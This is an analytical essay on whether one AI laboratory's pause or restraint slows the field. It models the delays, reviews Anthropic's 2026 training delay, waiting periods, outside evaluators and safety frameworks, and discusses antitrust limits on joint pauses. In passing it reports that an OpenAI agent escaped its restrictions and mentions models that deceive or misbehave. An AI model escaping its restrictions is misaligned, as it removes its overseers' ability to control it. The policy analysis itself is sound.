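Several groups had working copies of GPT-2 in August 2019, and only one had to publish for everybody to have the model. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed situations like this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If publishing a result would do more harm than good, and each group that could publish it tries to estimate the effect honestly, their estimates will still differ and some will be too optimistic. The group with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome for all of them.

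If *n* groups decide independently and each publishes with probability *p*, then

probability that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each group independently has a probability *p* = 0.1 of publishing, the chance that at least one of ten groups publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty groups, it is about 88%.

The formula also gives the effect of one group's restraint. If one of the ten decides never to publish, the chance that any group publishes falls only from 65% to 61%. If each group has a 10% chance of publishing every year, the first publication comes after 1.54 years on average with ten groups and 1.63 years with nine, so one group's decision never to publish delays it by about five weeks. Restraint matters much more when the group was sure to publish, because the chance then falls from 100% to 61%.

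Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that groups in this position defer to one another. They could discuss the evidence, vote, or each consider what the others' silence implies about its own judgement. If the ten groups published only when at least six were in favour, the probability of publication would drop from 65% to about 1 in 7,000.

When groups decide collectively and any one of them can block publication, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and too little useful work is published. The calculation also assumes that groups decide independently, which the developers of GPT-2 copies did not. Leahy changed his mind after a conversation, and Hugging Face and the GROVER team held back their larger models as OpenAI had. If one group's example halves each of the other nine groups' probability of publishing to 0.05, the chance that at least one publishes falls to 37%, a much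 larger reduction than the first group's silence would achieve alone.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement that they had told the American government first and did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

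Anthropic had handled an earlier result differently. In July it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publication exposed no one. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the December weaknesses concern algorithms now in use, and The Record quoted it as confirming that the discovery was valid. Publishing the details could help attackers before operators could replace the algorithms.

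But the companies could not announce the weaknesses without revealing that there was something to find, and the British agency's confirmation removed any doubt. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Each such detail helps other laboratories narrow their search, much as competitors learned from o1 that reasoning training was worth the money.

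According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, not just keep quiet about it, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The announcement supports her argument, since two companies had already found weaknesses independently. If those two companies paused, they would also know less about which other algorithms are unsafe.

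Withholding the methods is less demanding than a pause, because they need to stay secret only until operators have moved to newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement. Open-weight models are currently about seven months behind the leading models in hacking, but nobody has measured their lag in cryptographic research. Many organisations will probably also take longer to switch than Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before everyone else.

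## How much delay does a pause by one laboratory cause?

When a laboratory withholds a finished model, its own researchers can keep using it. A pause stops at least some of their work, so it is more likely to change when the world gets a result. The size of the change depends on how close the other laboratories are to that result and how much work really stops. Two simple models of discovery, one as a lottery and one as a race, give rough estimates of the delay.

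### Discovery as a lottery

Suppose several groups are looking for the same technique and nobody knows which approach will work. Each group has the same chance of finding it from one day to the next, however long the group has been looking. Let *R* be the groups' combined rate of discovery. The expected wait is then 1/*R*, or one year if *R* is one discovery a year.

Now let one group hold a share *s* of the total rate. If it quits for good, the others continue at the rate (1 − *s*)*R*, and the expected wait grows by

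1/((1 − *s*)*R*) − 1/*R* = (*s*/(1 − *s*)) × (1/*R*).

When a group doing a share *s* of the work quits, the wait for a result lengthens by the fraction *s*/(1 − *s*). If one of five equal groups quits, the wait grows by 25%, so one year becomes 15 months. If one of twenty quits, it grows by about 5%, which adds 19 days to a one-year wait.

This assumes that the researchers who quit do nothing else. If half of them join the other four groups and work just as well there, the field loses only a tenth of its effort and the wait grows by 11% instead of 25%.

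A temporary pause has a smaller effect. If the group stops for a time *P* and then returns at full strength, the expected delay is

(*s*/(1 − *s*)) × (1/*R*) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)*RP*)).

The last factor is the probability that one of the other groups makes the discovery during the pause. Because 1 − e^(−*x*) is never larger than *x*, the whole expression is never larger than *sP*. Intuitively, a field that loses a fifth of its effort for six weeks loses a fifth of six weeks' searching, or 8.4 days.

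The pause delays the discovery by about eight days if the expected wait was a year, but by only about five days if it was a month, since another group would probably have made the discovery before the pause ended.

The lottery model suits searches in which luck matters a great deal, such as those that led to the independent discoveries Merton and Barber found scattered over a decade or more. It fails where progress accumulates, because in the model a group that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. It therefore badly underestimates the effect of stopping a group that was about to finish.

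It also leaves out copying. One group's partial results often help the others, as o1 did, and a pause takes that help away. Finally, nobody knows how to measure *s*. Anthropic's share of the frontier depends on whether one counts laboratories, computing power or past breakthroughs.

### Discovery as a race

Training a larger language model is less like a lottery. The main steps are known, each takes a fairly predictable time, and a laboratory that is ahead this month will probably be ahead next month. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and stops all its work for *P* months. The leader now finishes *P* months late and the rival finishes on its usual schedule, *L* months after the leader's original date. The result arrives with whichever comes first, so

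delay = the smaller of *P* and *L*.

If the leading laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause delays the result by six weeks. A six-month pause delays it by only three months, because the rival gets there first. A pause by any other laboratory causes no delay.

The table compares the two models. The lottery column assumes a group with a fifth of the total rate and an expected wait of one year, and the race column assumes a three-month lead.

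| Length of the pause | Delay in the lottery | Delay in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 8 days | 6 weeks |
| Six months | 30 days | 3 months |
| Permanent | 3 months | 3 months |

A permanent exit causes the same delay in the race and the lottery only because of the numbers chosen. The difference for short pauses is more important. The leader in a race is certain to finish first, so each week of a short pause delays the result by a week, whereas a group in a lottery might not have won anyway, and its pause may then cause no delay.

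Real laboratories are somewhere in between, because they don't know who is ahead. Suppose one of two laboratories pauses, and it could be anywhere from three months behind the other to three months ahead, with every value equally likely. Half the time it is behind, and the pause changes nothing. On average, a six-week pause delays the result by about 17 days.

The race model also assumes that followers keep their pace while the leader stands still. If they depend on copying the leader, they slow down too. Let *c* be the fraction of their speed that they lose. By the end of the pause, the rival has done *cP* months less work than usual, so it is *L* + *cP* months behind where the leader would have been. The delay becomes

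the smaller of *P* and *L* + *cP*.

A six-month pause by a laboratory with a three-month lead causes a delay of three months if its rivals keep their speed, four and a half months if they slow by a quarter, and the full six months if they slow by half.

For a pause by one company, *c* is probably small. ChinaTalk found that Chinese laboratories gain many months from following American ones, but if Anthropic stopped, they could still follow OpenAI and Google. Copying would matter much more if all the American leaders slowed down together. ChinaTalk concludes that if they did so through limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research, they would lose part of their lead over China, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a laboratory that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less ground than one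 might expect.

A single number for a laboratory's lead is a simplification, because one company may be ahead in programming and another in mathematics. Each also knows little about what the others have not released.

### What Anthropic stopped in November 2026

In both models, a laboratory stops everything, whereas Anthropic stopped one activity and continued most of the others. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted more time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run again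 if necessary.

Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). It was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior technical leaders.

Mathur also writes that the company used the time to build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and to replace outside software with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before using an important new algorithm in training, it now checks whether the algorithm would make models less safe or harder to monitor. That check could redirect some of Anthropic's research as well as slow it, if the company rejects a technique that works well but hides what a model is doing.

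Smaller-scale research went on. In a note to his essay, Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for part of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Researchers also had recent models to work with. Three unreleased Anthropic models had finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

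Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, which affects its customers more than its research.

### Why the training delay may cost only days

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used the group's simulation of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining. In the median result, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

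Two or three days is 5–7% of six weeks. The figure is low because the decision stopped only one stage of the work. While the large run waits, researchers can keep testing algorithms, cleaning data and applying reinforcement learning to models they already have. The January run can use what they learn in November and December, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have.

The delay can also shrink over time. A laboratory that postpones one training run by six weeks might still start the next on its original date. If the dangerous capability would first have appeared in that later model, the postponement delays it only to the extent that the laboratory learns less in the meantime.

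A small change to the race model allows for this. If a fraction *a* of a laboratory's progress stops during a pause, the leader falls behind its schedule by *aP* instead of *P*. Lifland's result corresponds to an *a* of about 0.06. If *a* were 0.5, the same six-week pause would delay the leader by three weeks.

The true fraction may be higher than 0.06. Pretraining determines much of what a model can learn later, and small experiments do not always predict the results of a large run. Lifland's estimate is also for a company that postpones pretraining but continues its research, whereas Anthropic took more than 100 people off their previous work, which could slow that research.

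Lifland's project advocates a far longer slowdown, in which AI companies pause research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China, so it has some reason to regard Anthropic's step as inadequate. But he was much more positive about the waiting period, another of Anthropic's measures, which suggests that he wasn't simply dismissing whatever the company did.

### Waiting periods

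A waiting period is a fixed time after a model is trained during which its developer may not use it to build more capable models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, as an experiment, for every new model that advances the frontier. Staff may use the model sooner for work on safety, alignment and security, once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to extend the period.

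A waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build the next. Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would keep the process from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps to build the next one.

A single wait to use a new model causes little delay, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose the previous model makes them 1.8 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them twice as fast. In a 14-day wait, they would do as much work as in 12.6 days with the new model, so they would lose 1.4 days.

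The lost time adds up over many models, because each late model also delays the next one a little. A fixed wait also matters more as development speeds up. If a company trains a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait is about 12% of the cycle, but it would be almost half of a 30-day cycle.

Lifland estimated how far waiting periods would postpone two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher would match the best people at AI research and could therefore automate it completely. A "top-expert-dominating" AI could automate nearly all white-collar work. His median estimates are:

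| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to a top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day figures assume that a company keeps the rule throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, rather than waiting only once. The delay to the first milestone is about as long as the waiting period, and the delay to the second is nearly twice as long. That fits a process in which lost time accumulates and AI does more of the research between the two milestones than before the first.

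For the longer period, Lifland assumed that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption he called generous. Anthropic's experiment and Amodei's proposed law would apply only to models more capable than earlier ones, so people could disagree about which updates count. All four estimates are medians of wide ranges.

That assumption specifies which models are delayed, but not which companies must delay them. Lifland's example for readers includes an American developer labelled "Leading lab" and a Chinese developer. A two-month delay at the leading laboratory delays AI progress worldwide by two months, provided no rival overtakes it. The estimates therefore make most sense for a rule that binds every frontier company, as Amodei's law would.

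If Anthropic alone kept the rule, it would fall behind its own schedule by about the amounts in the table, but it could not delay the world by more than its lead. Once another company had caught up, further waiting would only let that company move ahead. The delay from a 14-day rule might stay within a lead of a few months until the first milestone. The delay from a 90-day rule probably would not, which is one reason to make the rule a law.

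Lifland thinks 60 to 90 days is a good first step but too short. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, is also keener than Amodei on capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap would apply to the experiments that Anthropic has continued during its training delay. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the project explains that it judges these measures by when AI above a given level is developed, so it gives little weight to a rule that postpones a product but not the underlying capability.

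### Can outsiders tell whether Anthropic paused?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article by a software developer who is sceptical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to proceed. The waiting period has the same problem, because the company draws the line between capabilities research and exempt safety research, and has not promised to publish a record of who used a new model and for what purpose.

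Much of this is right, but the author accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. In a stock-market filing on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month. The delay is more believable because a false statement in the filing could have serious legal consequences, but the filing does not establish how much work stopped.

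Independent evaluators could check more, because they could in principle see the training schedule and the records of internal use. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with the outside evaluators it had promised to admit. thezvi doubts that their access is as complete as promised, because Anthropic also wants to protect its trade secrets. Checking a start date should require less sensitive information than checking how a model was trained, so Anthropic could probably solve this part of the problem if it wanted to.

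Another objection is that Anthropic's rivals carried on. Freedom Bunker noted that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have trained them before Amodei announced the delay, so the releases are not evidence of how it responded. They do show that a capable competitor was close behind or level. In the race model, a long pause by Anthropic would therefore soon stop delaying anyone else.

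Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the second essay. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see a six-week delay as a cost, but says that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

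Amodei answers that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race with such short leads (Lotz). This is reasonable for Anthropic, because a company with a three-month lead that actually lost six weeks would have given up half that lead and perhaps many customers.

But the short leads that make a pause harmful to Anthropic also limit how much it slows AI development overall. If a rival is one month behind, a complete six-week pause would put Anthropic two weeks behind that rival and delay the frontier by only a month. Amodei was describing a sacrifice by one company, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive, so a six-week pause can set Anthropic back substantially and still delay those capabilities only slightly.

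### Does a week of pause cost more progress than it used to?

A six-week pause may now hold up more AI progress than a pause of the same length would have before. The best evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Their main measure was the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed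 to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

If progress is twice as fast as before, a complete six-week pause would lose as much progress as used to take 12 weeks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3, in which case the loss would be about eight or 18 weeks of progress at the earlier speed.

The estimate depends on the method used. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Alternatively, Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case comparing its models only with one another would be fairer.

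METR also warned that the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before the speed-up. However, some of the growth rates had risen further in recent months, and more automation could raise them again. Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

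Some outside evidence supports this. In April 2026, before METR's visit, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of the whole field, and attributed it to reasoning models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research (NDTV). Employees using the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. If that were a good measure of research speed, progress should have accelerated far more than twofold, so either employees overestimate how much the model helps or other parts of the work slow them down.

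If every leading company has sped up, the same gap in capability takes less time to close. Suppose Anthropic's lead over a rival was equal to four months of work at the old speed. If both now work twice as fast, the rival closes the gap in two months, so in the race model the longest delay that Anthropic could cause by stopping falls from four months to two. Anthropic also gives up more progress in a week of pause than it used to, and loses its lead more quickly.

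If Anthropic alone has sped up, its lead will grow, and a pause by Anthropic could delay the frontier longer. METR's two figures don't show which case is true, because a factor of 1.4 for all developers could mean that the others are accelerating more slowly or that the benchmarks measure Anthropic's models differently.

The cause of the acceleration also affects which kind of pause would lead to a long delay. METR, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's rough guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. By that estimate, if Anthropic is working at twice its old speed, it would work at only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help.

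If a laboratory postpones a pretraining run, its researchers keep nearly all the help they get from AI, because they can still use their existing models. They may even do more small-scale work during a six-week delay than they would have in 2024, so the delay may not lose twice as much progress as it would have then, even if progress is now twice as fast. A 14-day waiting period before using a new model does deprive researchers of that model's help. If each new model speeds up research more than the last one did, each 14-day wait will lose more progress than the one before.

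## Does one organisation's restraint spread to others?

In the race model, a pause delays a result only until the nearest rival gets there, so the length of the delay depends heavily on whether that rival pauses too. Suppose the leader stops for six months, with competitors one, three and nine months behind. If nobody copies the pause, the result arrives one month late. If the closest competitor also stops for six months, the delay is three months, and if the next one joins them, it is the full six. The last competitor could carry on without shortening the delay. Restraint therefore has to spread to the laboratories closest to the front, which have the most to gain by refusing, but not to every laboratory.

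### The "race to the top"

Amodei's case for the "race to the top" rests largely on recruitment. He writes that many people who join Anthropic choose it because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply the same kind of pressure, and any company can adopt a safety technique that another has published. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

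He says the strategy works best for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others, but that followers can use it too. He admits that leading also speeds up the field and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

Critics reply that the strategy speeds up the race it is meant to slow. A company that wants to lead needs frontier models, and to fund them it needs investors who expect it to win. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Rivals could use the same argument to raise money. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes how each laboratory may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going.

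An early example supports critics who doubt that restraint spreads. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Nobody followed its example. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March. But few outsiders knew about Anthropic's restraint at the time, so recruits and journalists had little chance to reward it.

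### Safety frameworks

The written safety framework is Anthropic's best example of a practice that spread. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to put matching safeguards in place before releasing a dangerous model, and to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

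OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to write frameworks of their own. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. By March 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, though Zhipu was not one of them.

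Anthropic was one of several influences. METR had helped to develop the idea and was recommending it to other companies. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit it held in November 2023. Some developers would probably have written a policy anyway, but Anthropic gave them a working example. In September 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

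Exceptions to safety commitments have spread along with the commitments themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

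With clauses like these, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. But a conditional promise is also easier to keep than an absolute one. In the middle range of Grace's game, each player does best by copying the other, so a promise of "we will if you will" supports mutual restraint, but only if each company can see what the others are doing.

Companies also revised promises without a rival forcing them to. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped that promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that a later version of the policy had replaced the original. It had recorded the change in a marked-up document on its website, but not in the main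 list of revisions.

The February 2026 version was a larger retreat, turning several of Anthropic's unilateral promises into recommendations for the industry. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders judged both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition fits the race model, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead. In the autumn, however, the company accepted new restrictions, including outside evaluators and the waiting period.

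The frameworks have had some practical effect. In 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work as Astra approached the critical level in OpenAI's own classification. But companies have been much more willing to copy each other in writing frameworks than to accept long delays because of them.

### Did other companies copy Anthropic's embedded evaluators?

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. About a day later, Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

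On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed a White House accord. They agreed to have an independent auditor or evaluator check their safety controls and a committee of directors oversee the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A signatory could satisfy the accord with an ordinary outside audit, without having evaluators work inside the company.

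The companies promised less once they had to negotiate details. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors.

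OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, but on narrower terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and METR's covers one large reinforcement learning run. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was a main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

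Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called this a retreat from Altman's promise. They had reason to be angry with the company, but the terms of the agreements support their claim. OpenAI said the agreements were a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Still, it had let outsiders examine unreleased models and training records they would not otherwise have seen, though no law required it to.

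Rivals may copy the weaker parts of Anthropic's approach too. Its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

Evaluators do not slow research by themselves, which is probably one reason the practice of using them spread. Anthropic gives up some secrecy and staff time by letting METR in, but it could lose its lead in a long pause.

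### Calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, although he had incorporated an AI company, xAI, the same month. No laboratory paused, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

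Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two would be much more useful now, because researchers can learn from models that do misbehave.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from laboratory employees, asked only for the ability to slow down later, so OpenAI and Anthropic could both endorse it without changing their plans. thezvi reproduces one count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed by 28 July. These percentages are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Amodei and Pachocki signed, but thezvi noticed hardly any signatories from Musk's company.

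Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed the letter but thought its cautious wording hid how dangerous the signatories believed AI to be. A blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Nobody who signed the 2026 letter threatened to stop work, whereas the OpenAI staff who signed a letter in November 2023 had threatened to leave and had somewhere to go.

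After Amodei's essay in September, leading figures at three other frontier companies publicly supported him. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compared their statements and found that all four treated slowing down as a future possibility rather than a present commitment. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, repeated his proposal for an American standards body like the one that supervises stockbrokers. It would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

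| Company | What a leading figure said in September 2026 | What the company did by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei asked the industry to slow down and promised to admit evaluators | Admitted METR, postponed a training run and adopted a waiting period |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators | Suspended some training after a security incident and signed four narrower assessments |
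| Google | Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction | Signed the White House accord and released four Gemini 4 models |
| xAI | Musk wrote that Amodei was right | Signed the White House accord |

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training within about ten weeks of each other, but it is not clear that either copied the other. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped its restrictions, and the company needed to fix this whatever its rivals did. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said the suspension had a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

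Google gave little sign of slowing down. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, said that being at the frontier was "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google's parent company expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects. Hassabis may have been sincere in supporting Amodei, but he no longer ran Google DeepMind, which would have had to slow down.

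### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a common limit until they could understand and monitor them better, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November. They wanted the limits to rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and suggested measuring models partly by their perplexity. In symbols,

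perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They left the limits to an agreement between laboratories, whereas Amodei wants a law that lets public agencies or licensed testers block a model.

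Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stop at the limit in pretraining and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic similarly objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, the limit might redirect research more than slow it.

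OpenAI also committed to publishing its perplexity figures, although they are commercially sensitive. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures within days and offered to collaborate. Disclosure had spread, but neither company had yet accepted a limit.

### Google and Project Maven

Google once gave up a kind of work that its rivals readily took on. In 2017 it began helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone video. When the work became public the following year, several thousand employees signed a petition against it and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

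Amazon and Microsoft did not follow Google. That October, Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both said their companies would keep working with the military. Palantir, a data analysis company, took up much of the Maven work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for a later version of the system. The main result of Google's departure was that the work moved to other companies. It may also have delayed the programme, though nobody has published a good estimate of the delay.

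Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika justified the change by saying that companies and countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. That July, the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Employees and journalists put pressure on Google over its Pentagon work in 2018, much as Amodei's theory would predict. But the Pentagon wanted the work done and could easily find another supplier. Companies that copied Google would also have had to refuse the Pentagon's money, whereas a company that copies a safety framework can still sell its product. A pause is more like Google's withdrawal, because a rival that also pauses loses time, and perhaps customers, to any company that carries on.

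### Verification and China

An agreement could remove the advantage of carrying on, but only if the companies could check that everyone was keeping it. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group on the effects of AI, wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead lists what else the companies would have to agree on, including what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

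Evaluators inside each company could check whether it is exercising restraint without passing trade secrets to competitors, but OpenAI's current agreements do not give them that job. A company might also move work to a site the evaluators never visit.

Amodei's main channels of influence are also much weaker in China. Few researchers choose between Anthropic and a Chinese laboratory, and Anthropic does not sell Claude there. Chinese companies have still adopted some safety practices. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry association. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also briefly delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters for safety reasons. Neither step committed a company to slower research, so the American lead would still largely determine how long a US-only slowdown could delay frontier AI research.

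### Antitrust law

American competitors may not be legally free to agree on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like one of these, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. A safety motive might not protect them, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected a group of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

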